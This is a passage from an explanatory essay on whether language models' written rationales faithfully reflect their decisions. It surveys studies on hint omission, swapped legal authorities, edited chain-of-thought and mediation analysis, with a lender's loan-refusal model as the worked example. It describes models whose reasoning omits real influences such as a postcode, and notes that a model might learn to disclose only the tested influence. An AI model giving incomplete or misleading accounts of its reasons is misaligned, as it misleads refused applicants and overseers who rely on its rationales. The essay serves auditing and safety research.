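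If the models omitted the hints only for lack of room, further attempts should sometimes include them. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor's remark, the chance was almost 90 per cent for Gemma-3-4B and below 50 per cent for the other two models. For the metadata and the black squares, extra attempts made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor's remark is incompleteness.

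That conclusion is generous because a model that mentions the hint in only 13 per cent of its responses to each question has a chance of 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89 of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts. The other 87 per cent of its responses would still omit the hint, which matters because a refused applicant gets only one rationale.

Zaman and Srivastava are more convincing when they say that an omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. If the postcode and the credit history both mattered, a rationale that cites only the credit history would be partly right.

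Their study also shows that automatic counts of mentions can be unreliable. The language model that checked for hints agreed with manual labels 80 per cent of the time, but it found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of those it reported were real. Because mentions were rare, the model could agree with most labels while missing most of the real mentions. The researchers repeated two of their other tests on responses with no hint words at all, and their findings held. A lender should read a sample of rationales before trusting a count.

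### Changing the ground that the rationale cites

Legal decisions suit this test because they are supposed to depend on a named authority, such as a statute or an earlier case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven open-weight models (8 to 70 billion parameters) to name the authority they relied on. The models named the correct one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of their responses. The researchers then kept the facts the same, replaced the authority with a different one and checked whether the verdict changed.

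| Dataset | What the researchers changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| CaseHOLD | The name of the precedent in an excerpt from a US decision | 0.0–21.7% |
| ECHR and SCOTUS | The article of the European Convention on Human Rights, or the area of US law, that the question asked about | 30.0–76.7% |
| ContractNLI | The obligation to look for in a confidentiality agreement | 43.3–50.0% |

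The models therefore named authorities much more consistently than they changed their verdicts in response to them. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the prompt required the models to name an authority, and they usually did so by repeating the question in their opening sentence. Also, even a model that applied each authority perfectly wouldn't change all its verdicts. If prison staff treat a prisoner in a way that violates neither Article 8 (on private life) nor Article 3 (on torture), "no violation" is the right answer to both questions.

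Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the facts violated exactly one of the two articles, so the right answer had to change. They also measured how often verdicts changed when they reworded the question without changing its meaning. As a further control, they replaced the article with an invented one. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed for Articles 8 and 3.

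| Model | Reworded question | Invented article | Other article, ordinary sample | Other article, right answer must change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 51.7% | 31.0% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% |

Rewording alone changed 14 to 23 per cent of verdicts, so a change after any edit is weak evidence about a single case. Across the ordinary sample, switching to the other article changed more verdicts than rewording did for every model, so the authority had some influence. Sadhu and colleagues ran the rewording test only for this pair of articles, so the results for the other datasets have no such baseline.

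The results for the invented article are harder to interpret. Half the cases in the ordinary sample violated Article 8, but an article that doesn't exist can't be violated. A model that reasoned correctly would therefore change its verdict in about half the cases, so a high figure in that column could reflect either instability or correct reasoning.

Even on the cases where the right answer had to change, a low rate of changed verdicts doesn't prove that a model ignored the authority, because it may have tried to apply it and made mistakes. If a model answers each of the two questions correctly 75 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, its verdict will change in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent of cases. On ContractNLI, the models were right 58 to 77 per cent of the time on the full sample, and changed 50.0 to 66.7 per cent of their verdicts when the right answer differed. Ordinary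 errors could account for most of that shortfall. They are a less likely explanation for Qwen3-8B's results on the human rights cases. Its accuracy was 88.9 per cent, so the same calculation predicts changes in about 80 per cent of cases, but only 48.1 per cent changed. This comparison is rough because the accuracy figure comes from the ordinary sample and covers only Article 8.

The samples were small, usually 30 cases per model. Llama-3.1-8B's 58.6 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 41.4 to 75.9, and only one of 30 comparisons between models remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Sadhu and colleagues use "consulted" to describe the models' behaviour and text, and make no claim about whether a model used the authority internally. They acknowledge that asking about a different article changes the whole question as well as the authority, and that their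 controls only partly separate these effects.

### Separating an effect from instability

A lender could apply the same controls and also look at the direction of the changes. Suppose it edits 100 applications in two ways. One moves the applicant into one of the twelve postcodes, and the other rewords the description of the applicant's job without changing its meaning.

| Edit | Approved, then refused | Refused, then approved | Total changes | Net shift towards refusal |
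|---|---|---|---|---|
| New postcode | 30 | 5 | 35 | 25 |
| Reworded job description | 8 | 7 | 15 | 1 |

The postcode total includes some changes that any edit would have caused. Random changes tend to go both ways and cancel out, so the net shift of 25 is better evidence that the postcode pushes the model towards refusal. The measure Marioriyad and colleagues used has this advantage, but it undercounts the choices that changed and misses a feature that helps some applicants and harms as many others.

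Net shifts describe a set of applications, so to learn about one applicant, the lender has to run both versions of that application many times. If the model refuses 46 times out of 50 with the original postcode and 4 times out of 50 with another, instability is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference.

### When more than one cause is enough

The low figures on CaseHOLD have another possible explanation. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text, which may have contained everything the model needed. They say they can't tell whether the models ignored the precedent or didn't need its name. Similarly, if the lender changed "clause 7(b)" to "clause X" but left the words "applicants need two years of credit history", the model would still have good reason to refuse the same people.

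The same problem can arise when an experimenter changes the reason itself that the rationale cites. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a short credit history or high card debts, and one applicant has both.

| Credit history | Card debts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen months | High | Refused |
| Ten years | High | Refused |
| Fourteen months | Low | Refused |
| Ten years | Low | Approved |

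The short history and the debts were each enough to cause the refusal, so lengthening the history alone or reducing the debts alone leaves it in place. Changing one thing at a time would therefore suggest that neither mattered. The rationale is incomplete because it cites only the fourteen months of history, but that was a real reason for the refusal.

When the experimenter changes both grounds together, as in the last row, this model approves the applicant, but the postcode model would still refuse. The experimenter can also start with a successful application and shorten the history. If the model then refuses, a short history is enough for a refusal. That doesn't prove it was the reason in the original case, where the debts were also enough.

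Some edits give the model a new reason for its verdict. A ten-year credit history on a nineteen-year-old's application looks like an error or fraud, and the model may still refuse the application for that reason. The experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the length of the history had never mattered. Changing the applicant's age as well would make the case believable, but it would also mean changing two things at once. It is often easier to choose applicants for whom the edited value would be ordinary.

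### Changing the text of the rationale

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed several tests of whether a model relies on the reasoning it has written. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they removed some or all of the reasoning and asked for an answer. On algebra problems, this often changed the answer, and the answers with full reasoning and with none differed more than 60 per cent of the time. On three sets of school science questions, those two answers differed less than 10 per cent of the time.

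In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. One problem stated that 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2 per cent. When they changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 per cent, found no such option, and chose 4.67 per cent. The question still contained the right number, so the model had evidently followed the altered reasoning.

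Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. They also note that reasoning written after a decision could still be accurate, so an unchanged verdict after the edit doesn't show that the reasoning is false.

Some edits to reasoning produce unnatural text. Lanham and colleagues replaced whole passages with rows of dots, and accuracy on some tasks fell slightly below the level with no reasoning at all, perhaps because such text was rare in the model's training data. After an edit like that, the verdict might change only because the text is unusual.

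An edit can also give the model a new answer to copy. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes tests on models that navigate using images and written reasoning. Substituting a fixed passage of reasoning had changed the models' decisions, but a model might have just copied a phrase such as "turn right". The researchers therefore kept each model's description of the scene and reversed only the direction in its conclusion. Performance still got worse, though slightly less than with the fixed passage. This shows that a passage can have an effect even when it describes the actual scene, but the edited text still stated a direction, so a model that copied the last direction it read would have given the same result. This is label leakage again, except that the model reading the leaked answer is the one that produced the reasoning. A lender could avoid it by removing any statement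 of the verdict, changing "fourteen months" to "ten years" in the remaining text, and asking the model to decide.

### How much of an effect passes through the text

If the experimenter already knows that the postcode affects verdicts, causal mediation analysis can estimate how much of the effect is direct and how much comes through changes in what the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava used this method on reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

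Write x for the original prompt, xₕ for the prompt with the hint, and c and cₕ for the reasoning that the model wrote for each. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer when the model sees prompt x and reasoning c. Averaged over the questions,

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the verdict from adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from keeping the old prompt but substituting the reasoning that the hint produced. For the lender, the hint could be an address in one of the twelve postcodes.

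| Postcode on the application | Postcode for which the model wrote the reasoning | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 10% |
| One of the twelve | Ordinary | 30% |
| Ordinary | One of the twelve | 60% |

The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 50. Most of the postcode's influence therefore acts through the written reasons, even if they mention only the fourteen months. The two effects needn't add up to the total, because a postcode and the reasoning that goes with it may reinforce or weaken each other.

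With the professor's remark, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was often about as large. It was generally larger when the metadata gave away the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. A 70-billion-parameter model also showed indirect effects. But in Qwen3-32B, the reasoning written after a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

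Zaman and Srivastava correctly take these results as evidence that the reasoning was not purely post-hoc. The results show that the model relied on the text, but not that the text was faithful.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces a model's internal states at the words of its reasoning and measures how far performance falls. It subtracts the effect of matched control replacements, much as the rewording test allows for verdicts that any edit would change. In some cases the remaining effect was close to zero, although the text looked plausible. In others it was substantial but confined to a narrow range of the model's layers. The effect varied between models and tasks, so a lender can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

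### When one factor stands in for the whole decision

Changing the postcode tests only whether the postcode affects the verdict. Even if it never does, the model might still be responding to the applicant's surname or employer, or to the wording of a covering note. Zaman and Srivastava similarly describe planted hints as a test of whether a model reports one known influence. Results from Hase and Potts suggest that a model could pass such a test by learning to disclose only that influence.

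Testing every field separately would help, but it would miss influences that appear only in combination. If the lender's model counts high repayments against applicants only in the twelve postcodes, an experimenter who changed the postcode for applicants with no debts would find no effect. A form with 20 fields has 190 pairs to test, and each field can take many values. The automated investigators that Karvonen and colleagues used can search more widely than a person, but they still test only the hypotheses they generate.

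The test is more sensitive when the applications are borderline. A bankrupt applicant with no income will be refused wherever they live, so changing their postcode reveals nothing. The probability of refusal can also be more informative than the verdict, because it may rise from 55 to 90 per cent without changing the outcome.

Suppose changing the postcode reverses a refusal, but the rationale given is that the applicant's housing costs are probably too high. The model may have estimated those costs from the address. If so, the rationale names an intermediate step between the postcode and the verdict, and the reversal alone doesn't show that the rationale is false. To check this, the experimenter could state the applicant's actual rent on the form and change the postcode again. If the verdict no longer changes, the estimate of housing costs probably explains the effect. If it still changes,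 the postcode matters in some way that is missing from the rationale.
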